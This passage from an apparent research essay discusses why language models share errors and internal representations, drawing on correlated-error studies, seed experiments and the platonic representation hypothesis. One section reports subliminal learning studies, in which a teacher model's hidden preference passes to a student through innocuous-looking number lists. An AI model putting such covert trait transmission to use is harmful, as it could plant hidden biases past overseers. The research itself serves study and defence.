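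The format of a test can also contribute to agreement among models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. After overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters. The preference stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options, and it came mostly from one small model.

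In the study by Kim and colleagues, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on roughly 3,000 Helm questions, about 22% of the total, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Tempting wrong options could hardly produce such a match, so the models probably share a closer source than general web text, perhaps even the same weights.

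Models' errors also correlate when they estimate numbers instead of choosing from a list of options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen models on Fermi estimation, the rough calculation of unfamiliar quantities. Repeated answers from one model scattered independently around that model's average for the question. But the models' averages tended to miss in the same direction, with correlations between models of about 0.64 to 0.83 depending on the measure. Errors were not distinguishably more alike among models of the same family than among other models. Averaging thirty answers from one model therefore reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

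*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. By the formula above, the three models would count as about 1.2 independent models. The correlation probably overstates how much they have in common, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If a very unlikely event happens, even well-calibrated forecasters with separate sources will all have a large error in the same direction.

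Spiro also compared models' and people's errors by topic. Human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases, and Spiro concludes that the models inherited these biases from human text. The comparison covers only five topics, so it is at most suggestive.

### How many models is a panel worth?

Developers often use language models as judges to decide which of two answers is better, and some take a vote among several judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to such panels. Its main panel had ten judges, made by using each of five open-weight models with two kinds of prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Hidden Clones* (2026) used a related measure and found that seventeen models that answer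 questions about images were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 effective voters, although they belonged to eight families.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91 to 93% of the time on the main test used by Hossain and colleagues. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent models. Their vote is still useful, since the majority was right 93% of the time, but a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models would be.

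Shared web text doesn't fit all the results, although it is an obvious possible cause of correlated errors. Open-weight models also learn from the web, yet the error correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. Hossain and colleagues suggest that similarly capable models share more of their errors, and say that their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the correlation between judges' errors. Where the key is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, and such items make up a larger share of a strong judge's errors. For the ten open-weight judges, randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation. The effect would be larger for judges that miss only 8% of the items.

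### Errors that lower the loss

Darwin's principle relies on useless traits, but a false belief is often useful to a language model. If the corpus repeats an error, a network that also repeats it predicts the text better.

Suppose 70% of the training passages about some question give the wrong answer and 30% give the right one. A network that matches those frequencies has an average loss of about 0.61 on that answer. A network that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 has a loss of about 1.64, so training will push it toward the error. In biological terms, the error is an adaptation to the corpus, even though it makes the network worse at describing the world.

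Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how far training filters out errors. The networks learned from 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, networks with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%, which means they filtered out the errors slightly. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8% at every size tested. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being shorter. These networks were very small, and one false rule of a different design did lose some probability. Still, errors are most likely to survive training when they have a pattern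 that a network can learn, and separate networks can all learn the same pattern.

Shared errors remain good evidence of shared text, because the $1/p$ rule depends on how probable a trait would be without the common source. A trait's usefulness weakens the evidence only if it makes the trait probable without that source. Associating the letters "dog" with barking helps a network predict English, but a network that had never seen English would almost certainly not make that association. Similarly, learning a false date that many websites repeat lowers the loss only on text that contains it.

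We can't use this evidence to decide between the ancestry and environment readings, since both assume the same shared text. If a developer corrected the false date throughout the corpus and trained two such networks again from scratch, we would expect the error to disappear under either reading.

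## Experiments that separate data, starting weights and architecture

Researchers can change part of the training text, the network's architecture or its starting weights while keeping the rest fixed, to separate their effects. Some of these experiments also help to show whether networks copy a shared trait from the corpus or each develop it independently. Correcting a false date in the corpus would be less informative, because it would only confirm that the text matters.

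### Number patterns with periods of two, five and ten

The clearest case is the study of number representations by Fu and colleagues. They trained networks of several designs, most with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The tokenizer gave every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, so each number $n$ had a single vector $e(n)$ in the embedding table. To find patterns that repeat as $n$ increases, the team used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into regular waves. The power of the wave that repeats every $T$ numbers is

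$$P_T = \frac{1}{N}\left(\left\|\sum_n e(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right\|^2 + \left\|\sum_n e(n)\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right\|^2\right),$$

where $N$ is 1,000 and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The power is high when the vectors rise and fall in step with that wave.

The power had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every design. The designs included the Transformer, the basis of most current language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. Older word embeddings such as GloVe had the same peaks. So did a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than their neighbours.

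The networks differed in a more useful property. Fu and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier, which can only draw straight boundaries, could sort the vectors by the remainder when $n$ is divided by $T$. For $T = 10$, the remainder is the last digit. They scored the classifier with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

$$\kappa = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

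| System | Kappa for $T = 2$ | Kappa for $T = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Frequency of each number in the text | chance | chance |

A kappa of 85 for $T = 10$ means that the classifier got the last digit right for about 87% of numbers.

A theorem in the paper explains how a system can have the peaks without this sorting. If the vectors have no power at period $T$ or at the shorter waves that fit evenly into it, the average vector is the same for every remainder, and no linear classifier can beat chance. The converse fails. The power can be as large as you like while the best linear classifier stays as close to chance as you like. To prove this, Fu and colleagues place each number on a line at

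$$e(n) = A\,r + B\,m,$$

where, for $T = 10$, $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the number with its last digit removed. The power at period 10 and its shorter waves depends only on $A$. Let $A$ be 5. If $B$ is 0.03, all multiples of ten lie between 0 and 3, all numbers ending in 1 lie between 5 and 8, and so on, so nine cuts separate the ten digits. If $B$ is 31, the number 10 lands at 31, between 6 (at 30) and 7 (at 35), and the last digits are mixed up along the whole line. The power is the same in both cases.

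Something similar happened in the LSTM. It had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but its vectors also varied so much among numbers with the same last digit that the groups overlapped.

The team then removed particular kinds of information from the text, or from the part the network could see at once, and trained new Transformers.

| Change | Kappa for $T = 10$ |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
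| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers replaced with runs from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed in any of these conditions, so the frequencies of the numbers alone are enough to produce them. The sorting depends on the words around a number, the other numbers nearby and the wider context.

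### Copied or built?

The peaks seem to be copied from the text, since they are present before any network is trained on it and remain when almost all other information about the numbers is removed. Each network still had to develop the peaks in its own vectors through gradient updates, but this took little more than reproducing a pattern already in the text.

The sorting by remainder looks more like something each network builds, since the frequencies alone don't provide it and an LSTM trained on the same text didn't develop it. But the difference between copying and building is one of degree, because part of the pattern is already in the counts of which words occur near each other. PPMI, an old method that makes word vectors from those counts with simple arithmetic, reached a kappa of 27.1 for $T = 10$ on the same text. A Transformer that never saw two numbers together reached 45.0, and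 one trained on the full text reached 85.4.

Fu and colleagues call both similarities convergent evolution. The term fits the sorting better than the peaks, because a list of number frequencies also has the peaks and hasn't adapted to anything. Every network does have to match those frequencies to predict the text well, and each does so separately, so a defender of the environment reading could still apply the term to the peaks. But this makes the peaks weak evidence about how numbers are best represented, since they mainly reflect which numbers people write.

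The strongest evidence for separate construction comes from networks that never saw ordinary text. The team trained Transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits. These networks also developed the peaks, and linear classifiers sorted their vectors almost perfectly for 2, 5 and 10. The tokenizer split long numbers into blocks of three digits, so the networks had to compute each block of the answer as a remainder after division by 1,000. When every number in the sum fitted into one token, the task no longer required remainders. The results then varied with the seed and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), and the classifiers stayed near chance.

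Changing the number system changed the result too. Networks trained on addition in base 15 sorted numbers by their remainders when divided by 3, 5 and 15, while those trained in base 16 did no better than chance. Text and sums can thus lead to the same representation in networks that share no documents, though the networks do share base ten and a tokenizer, both of which people chose.

### What the architecture contributes

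An LSTM with four layers did no better than one with twelve, so depth didn't explain the failure. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, raised kappa from chance to 85 for $T = 2$ and to 39 for $T = 10$. Powell and Mariscal's test for parallel evolution was whether shared machinery causes the particular features that two lineages share. Residual connections seem to pass that test here, unlike Pax6 in the case of eyes. If two Transformers both sort numbers by last digit, their common design is part of the reason.

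Architecture can also make networks look alike before training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to fourteen language models from eight families and compared their representations of the last token of each problem. They repeated the comparison with untrained versions of the models, whose weights were random.

| Similarity measure | Untrained pairs | Trained pairs |
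|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Shared nearest neighbours, out of five | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Training made these models less alike. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from the constraints of the Transformer design. The untrained networks had not been trained on any text, so they can't have inherited that similarity from a corpus or acquired it by adapting to one. The nearest biological counterpart is inherited developmental machinery.

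CKA has known weaknesses, several of which Usama and Chang list. It can change when a representation changes in ways that don't affect what the network does, and the statistics of the inputs can raise it. It can also be too high when there are few inputs and each representation has many numbers, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates with random data. And it can miss large changes. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, researchers deleted a layer's principal components, the main directions along which its representations vary. They had to delete almost all of them before the layer's CKA similarity to the original fell below that of the same layer in a network with another seed. The neighbour score measures similarity differently, though, and it was also higher for the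 untrained models. Its chance level with 800 problems is below 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the overlap between untrained models.

The average for trained models also combines very different values from earlier and later layers. Usama and Chang split each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The trained models had a CKA of 0.875 before that point, about the same as the untrained average, but only 0.274 after it. The divergence that comes with training is therefore mostly in the later layers, where the models compute their answers.

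The study shows that a high similarity score between two trained networks is not by itself evidence of a shared corpus or a shared world. A researcher also has to know what the same two designs would score with random weights. The study doesn't show that training on one shared corpus would drive networks apart, because its models came from different developers and had learned from different text.

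Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems most of them got right (0.830). This fits poorly with the environment reading, which predicts that well-adapted networks will be most alike. Mathematics problems did show the predicted pattern, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods while other kinds of reasoning have many, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and say it needs separate testing.

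### The same text from different seeds

Architecture and corpus can both stay fixed while the seed changes. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, did this with five *PolyPythias* runs at each of the five sizes. They compared the networks' predictions, not their internal representations. Agreement between two runs is

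$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)\right],$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two runs give to the next token, and the average is over many contexts. It is zero for identical predictions and falls as they differ more. It did not simply rise during training.

| Training step | Agreement between runs | What the networks are learning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Hardly changes | Very little, so all tokens are about equally likely |
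| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | How to use it better |

The sharp fall is surprising because the networks kept getting better at predicting the same text the whole time. But two networks can both improve while their predictions move apart. Suppose that "pepper" and "vinegar" each follow some phrase half the time. Early on, both networks might give each word a probability of 0.1, so they agree perfectly and have an average loss of 2.30. Later, one gives "pepper" 0.8 and "vinegar" 0.2, and the other does the reverse. Each network's average loss has fallen to 0.92, but their predictions are now far apart. Learning from the same text guarantees that two networks agree closely only when both match that text closely.

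The smallest networks disagreed about as much at the end of training as at the start. The networks agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They disagreed more on infrequent tokens after training than before it.

Both readings of shared data can explain this. On the ancestry reading, networks copy rare words less faithfully because they have fewer examples to copy from. On the environment reading, selection on rare words is weak because mistakes about them add little to the total loss. Either way, a shared corpus makes networks alike mainly where it gives them a lot of evidence. At the training step where agreement peaked, the networks had learned little more than token frequencies, the same kind of information that produces the peaks in the number vectors.

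Fehlauer and colleagues tested a small sample of English text, and they warn that the gradual increase in step size at the start of training may have influenced the early phases.

These runs changed the starting weights and the order of the documents together. The *PolyPythias* collection also includes models with 160 million weights that were meant to change only one of the two. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the three models meant to have new starting weights had them at step 0, but that the original model's weights had replaced them by step 1. Anyone who used these models to measure the effect of starting weights was therefore comparing networks with the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues trained new models, and confirmed that the three runs they used from the main series began with different weights.

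### A preference passed on through numbers

Tang and colleagues needed these models to study subliminal learning, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the original experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The resulting data never mentions cats.
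3. The researchers fine-tune another model, the student, on these lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers that it is the cat.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same model, but not between models with separate starting weights. Their theoretical explanation is that the preference is a small shift in the teacher's weights, which slightly changes everything the teacher produces, including its numbers. Training a student with the same original weights to imitate those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. In an unrelated network the same weights have different functions, so imitating the numbers needn't transfer the preference.

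This would be a trait that passes only between relatives, but later work has weakened that conclusion. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent between models derived from the same model, but can also occur between unrelated models when the questions put to the teacher cover a wide range of topics.

Tang and colleagues found some transfer in every combination they tried, even when students were trained on plain numbers. They gave students prompts such as "My favorite animal is the" and measured how much more probability a student gave to the teacher's favourite animal than a control student did. The control students were trained on an unbiased model's numbers. In the next table, which covers models with 160 million weights, a student counts as a success if it scored higher than every control.

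| What teacher and student share | Successes | Median rise among successes |
|---|---|---|
| The same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not document order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Document order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights therefore help but are not necessary. However, most of the effect disappeared when two networks started with the same weights but were trained on the same documents in a different order. The strong transfer occurs between models that share trained weights, which is also the clearest case of homology between networks.

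Part of the signal was in how often the biased teacher began its answers with each number. The team measured these frequencies and used them to draw numbers at random, making artificial lists in which the order meant nothing. In three models of the Pythia family, students trained on these lists still acquired between 40% and 92% of the preference. In four OLMo models, built by a different organisation, students acquired only 5% to 36%.

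When students learned instead from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities, models that shared weights had no consistent advantage. The list includes probabilities for animal names, even where the text mentions no animals, so an unrelated student could learn the preference fairly directly. In one version, the team kept only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison then cut the transfer sharply, but some remained between copies of the same model. In a similar test with a small teacher and a larger student, almost none remained. Transfer between unrelated models seems to depend mostly on signals with a common meaning, while related models can also pick up something specific to their weights. Tang and colleagues caution that they may have missed some animal-related tokens.

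Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights of a small model. Most of their detailed experiments used small models and preferences for animals. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much fine-tuning that the students had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

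### Cross-fostering and replayed evolution

Biologists have long separated inheritance from upbringing by cross-fostering, which means moving eggs or newborn young to another family's nest. If the young grow up to resemble siblings raised elsewhere, the cause is probably genetic, and if they resemble unrelated nestmates, it is probably the nest. Researchers did this for song with the foster-reared Java sparrows described earlier. Engineers can do it more cleanly with networks by training copies of the same random starting weights on different corpora, because nothing has influenced those weights before training, while a chick has already been affected by its mother's egg before it is moved.

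Experiments on bacteria add a way to measure chance. In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues took twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that had evolved separately on the sugar glucose. They founded three new populations from each and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. This design separates three influences:

- Adaptation is the average change across all the populations.
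- History is the difference between populations with different founders.
- Chance is the difference between populations with the same founder.

Fitness on maltose ended up similar almost regardless of the founder, so adaptation had largely erased the effect of history. Cell size, which mattered less for fitness, still depended heavily on history and chance. For networks, the loss corresponds to fitness, and an internal representation may be more like cell size. If many representations give an equally low loss, networks can perform equally well and still differ internally because of their starting weights.

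A later experiment separated deep from shallow history. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* started with four wild strains of *E. coli* (deep history), each in its original form and in three versions with an added beneficial mutation (shallow history). The researchers evolved three populations of each of these sixteen types in each of four environments for 2,000 generations. Both kinds of history affected how fitness changed, but only the recent mutations did so predictably. Blount et al. (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, review such experiments and conclude that history matters more as lineages accumulate differences, and that repeatable outcomes are common if defined broadly, for instance as changes to the same gene rather than the same mutation. A comparison of networks may likewise find the same feature in every run,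 but produced by a different arrangement of weights.

### A two-by-two example

The simplest cross-fostering experiment with networks has four kinds of pair. The similarity scores here are invented.

| | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same corpus | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Different corpora | 0.45 | 0.40 |

All the networks have the same architecture. The pairs in the top left read their documents in different orders, since otherwise they would be almost exact copies. The effect of the corpus is the difference between the row averages:

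$$\frac{0.80+0.70}{2} - \frac{0.45+0.40}{2} = 0.325.$$

The effect of the starting weights is the difference between the column averages:

$$\frac{0.80+0.45}{2} - \frac{0.70+0.40}{2} = 0.075.$$

In this example, sharing a corpus raises the score more than four times as much as sharing starting weights. The two effects also interact slightly, since sharing starting weights adds 0.10 when the corpus is the same and only 0.05 when it isn't. Pairs that share neither still score 0.40, which could come from the architecture, from overlap between the corpora or from the world that both corpora describe. Testing an untrained pair would give some idea of the architecture's contribution.

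Tang and colleagues' results for the OLMo models form a real table of this kind. Each number is the median rise in preference, in percentage points, among students that beat every control.

| | Same starting weights | Different starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same corpus | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Different corpora | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The same arithmetic gives 4.2 points for the corpus and 2.9 for the starting weights, but these averages are misleading because nearly all the benefit comes from sharing both. In the top-left cell, the teacher and student are also copies of one finished model, so they share much more than a corpus and starting weights.

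If a careful experiment did find a corpus effect of 0.325, a defender of the ancestry reading would take it as the similarity that networks inherit from the text, and a defender of the environment reading would take it as the similarity that comes from adapting to the text. Cross-fostering works for birds because biologists already know that the egg carries the genes and the nest does not. They can use the experiment to measure how much each contributes, but neither they nor researchers studying a corpus can use it to decide which contribution should be called inheritance.

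Experiments can help resolve the disagreement by separating the effect of the material in a corpus from the effect of what the networks are trained to do. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) first varied the material by training pairs of small networks with the same architecture on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. The networks' similarity, measured by CKA, generally rose with the overlap, both for image classifiers and for small language models.

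They then trained both networks in each pair on the same images but varied the tasks. Every image in a new dataset showed a coloured shape and a digit. In some pairs, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In others, both learned to name the shape, the digit and the colour. The networks became more alike as their tasks overlapped more. This favours the environment reading to some extent, since inheriting the same images would not by itself explain the difference. But the labels, which people chose, are also part of the training data. They also became more detailed as the overlap increased, going from 8 or 10 categories to 800, and the extra detail could itself have made the networks more alike.

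## How each reading changes the platonic representation hypothesis

Two networks can become more alike because they share data or tasks, without representing the world more accurately. In the platonic representation hypothesis, Huh and colleagues claim that networks are also converging on a statistical model of the world that produced their data. They distinguish this from the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent things alike, as all happy families are alike in Tolstoy's novel. Successful networks could share a representation that fits their training data well but the world badly, so the hypothesis needs an argument linking that representation to the world.

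### From one world to one representation

The argument has four steps:

1. There is a single world, which Huh and colleagues call Z.
2. Images (X) and text (Y) are both projections of Z, as when a photograph and a description record the same scene.
3. A network that models its data well recovers the statistics of events in Z.
4. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text therefore converge on the same representation.

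Huh and colleagues prove a version of the third step for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into words. Both mappings are bijective, which means that each event always produces the same observation and no two events produce the same one. Anyone could therefore work out the event from either the image or the words.

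The proof covers contrastive learners, which train on pairs of observations. Some pairs occurred close together in time, and the others are random. The learner assigns each observation $x$ a vector $f(x)$ and uses the dot product of two vectors, a measure of their similarity, to tell the two kinds of pair apart. With enough data, and if the world is smooth enough, the best solution satisfies

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

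where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is how often the two observations occur close together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often.

Suppose that crows make up 10% of observations, ravens 10% and fields 20%.

| Pair | Expected by chance | Actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
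| Crow and field | 2% | 6% | 1.10 |
| Raven and field | 2% | 1% | −0.69 |
| "Crow" and "field", if writers call both birds crows | 4% | 7% | 0.56 |

If writers have a separate word for each bird, the words occur together exactly as often as the images do. A text learner and an image learner then learn the same similarities, although one set of vectors may be rotated relative to the other. If writers use one word for both birds, the text learner has a single value of 0.56 where the image learner has two different values, and more training on the same captions can't recover the distinction.

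Real data can sometimes come close to the ideal. Huh and colleagues measured which colours occur together in small photographs and compared the result with how language models represent colour words. Both arrangements of colours roughly resembled the one people perceive.

The proof supports the ancestry reading more than its Platonic name suggests. Each learner recovers the co-occurrence statistics of its own data, and the two sets of statistics match because the proof assumes that both kinds of data preserve the statistics of one world. In a newer theorem with a similar premise, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that separately trained models match up to a rotation if their data render one world and their training pairs relate the same states of that world. Neither theorem establishes whether a real corpus meets these conditions.

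Huh and colleagues also allow a more modest interpretation, in which an "event" is just a label for observations and has no physical meaning. The joint distribution of those labels would then be the platonic reality. This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but a network could converge on such a reality by learning the statistics of an unreliable encyclopedia.

### The experiments of 2024

The comparison of 78 vision models used photographs of scenes from the Places-365 collection. The strong models resembled one another, but all 78 had learned from images, so their agreement could reflect something common to photographs. Huh and colleagues therefore also compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They calculated a neighbour score by comparing each picture's ten nearest pictures in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest captions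 in a language model.

Language models that predicted text better had higher alignment scores. They also tended to do better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. But alignment only reached 0.16 out of 1, so about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

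CLIP models, which learn from captioned images, aligned more closely with language models than the other vision models did, but their alignment fell after further training to classify images. Both readings can explain the closer alignment, since captions give the network material to copy and also determine what it must represent to do its training task. The later fall fits the environment reading slightly better, because the new task changed what the network had to represent.

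### If shared data is ancestry

On the ancestry reading, agreement between networks shows that they have copied the contents of their corpus accurately. An editor who finds two matching manuscripts of a chronicle can reconstruct the text they were copied from, but doesn't know whether the chronicler was honest. Better copying would make networks more alike, and would also preserve the corpus's errors more exactly.

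Huh and colleagues accept part of this. They expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less, but to reflect them more accurately. They also suggest that scaling may reduce false statements, provided future training data are a sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements.

Networks can agree about things that don't exist. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out that the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar neighbours, including the words for "serpent" and "monster". Pictures of dragons are likewise close to pictures of serpents. The ancestry reading easily explains this agreement, because writers and artists learn about dragons from earlier stories and pictures.

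The ancestry reading has more trouble with language and vision models that share no training files. Their common source would have to be the people who produced both kinds of data. Ramidi and Scharp describe two people looking at a dog, one photographing it and the other describing it. They trace the shared structure to patterns in human experience, which the world causes but people also shape. Cameras, for example, usually record only the wavelengths that human eyes can see. The two corpora therefore share a human source, but a photograph of a dog doesn't copy anyone's idea of a dog, so "ancestry" fits this case less well than it fits a dragon story.

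### If shared data is an environment

On the environment reading, networks agree because the corpus and the training task leave few good solutions. The three pressures described earlier are meant to explain why there are so few. Convergence is then more informative than copying would be, because it shows that something constrains networks that could have represented their data in many ways to represent it the same way.

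The constraint still comes from the dataset. Training lowers the average loss on the corpus, while a model of reality would need a low average loss on the world:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{dataset}}[\mathcal{L}(f,x)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{reality}}[\mathcal{L}(f,x)].$$

Huh and colleagues argue that as data grows, networks that fit their training data better also fit the world better. That is plausible if the new data covers more of the world. But if photographers nearly always show sheep in meadows, a network won't learn what sheep look like indoors from a million more of their photographs. The environment reading therefore also needs an argument connecting the corpus to the world.

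Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a further difficulty, which they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses. Similarity scores likewise can show that two networks organise pictures alike, but not what their internal states represent. Landau and Keren think that finding this out also requires knowing what the rest of the network does with those states. In their view, the evidence would look the same if large datasets merely led models to organise information in similarly useful ways, without bringing them closer to reality.

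### Shadows of the same world

In reply to worries about shared data, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". If two networks have no training data in common, they can't have become alike by learning the quirks of one dataset. The world is then a natural candidate for what they share, whether we think of the data as ancestry or environment.

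The strength of this reply depends on how separate the two data streams are. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley researcher who advised three of the paper's four authors, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. He adds that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. His objection concerns the test data, so it doesn't explain how separately trained networks came to agree on those pictures and captions, but it does limit how far we can generalise from that agreement.

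Ramidi and Scharp separate several claims that the hypothesis combines. Networks might share a structure, and share more of it over time, without that structure being accurate. The structure might also be accurate without describing reality at its most fundamental level. Similarity scores are direct evidence only about whether networks share a structure and whether the sharing increases. Huh and colleagues found a link between alignment and test performance, which is some evidence of accuracy, but the tests, too, consist of questions that people wrote.

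The 2024 paper lists several limitations of its own:

- **Missing information.** Words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues suggest that alignment can rise only as far as the information shared by the two kinds of data allows. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did align better with pictures.
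- **Uneven convergence.** Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, partly because its hardware is expensive and slow, which limits the training data.
- **Researchers' preferences.** Developers often want systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that run well on existing computers. Both habits could make networks alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

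Researchers' preferences are awkward for both readings, because they can make networks alike even when neither the corpus nor the world does.

### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Biologists use the word Umwelt for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light but not red, so a flower can have markings that matter to a bee but are invisible to a person. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. An animal's Umwelt depends on its senses, body, goals, energy supply and surroundings, and a network's depends on its architecture, training data and objective.

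Like Kulveit's Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis, this is an environment reading, but it gives more weight to differences. Bosch and colleagues expect systems to become alike where their constraints overlap and remain different elsewhere. They argue that many differences are systematic and useful to the systems that have them, whereas on the platonic view, as they describe it, whatever a system doesn't share with the others is noise or a failure to reach the best representation.

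Their evidence comes from differences among species, people and networks. Bogong moths have visual neurons tuned for navigating by the stars, and mantis shrimp have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three. People from different cultures can be subject to different visual illusions, and learning to read or playing a lot of Pokémon in childhood can produce specialised brain regions. Most standard image classifiers rely on texture, while people rely more on shape, and better performance doesn't always make a network more like a brain.

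Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that have rich data and perform many tasks, so a moth with specialised eyes is a weak counterexample. Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that began with different random weights, and this evidence is stronger. Two such networks can have exactly the same data, architecture and objective, so these differences can't be adaptations to different constraints.

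Bosch and colleagues' best point is that most of the networks researchers have compared share a "human-centric Umwelt". Vision models learn from photographs that people took and categories that people named, and engineers based parts of the architectures on ideas about the brain. The networks' agreement with one another and with human brains may therefore show only that they belong to one cluster among many. Bosch and colleagues suggest looking for the edges of this cluster by varying the data, tasks and designs much more widely, for instance with smell or echolocation.

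Universal representations remain possible. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers all reveal solid objects that block an animal's way, so every animal might represent such objects. Bosch and colleagues explain these cases as overlap between Umwelten. A defender of the platonic view could reply that the overlap exists because the objects exist. The two sides disagree more about how many other things every animal might represent than about solid objects.

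### Larger networks and inflated scores

Later researchers have asked whether the reported convergence was real. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger networks can score higher without being more alike. Wider networks have more values in each representation, and CKA can be too high when there are many values and few inputs. Deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match.

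Their correction gives each picture a random caption in place of its own, finds the best match between layers again, and repeats this many times. Let $\tau$ be the score that only about 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceed. The corrected score is

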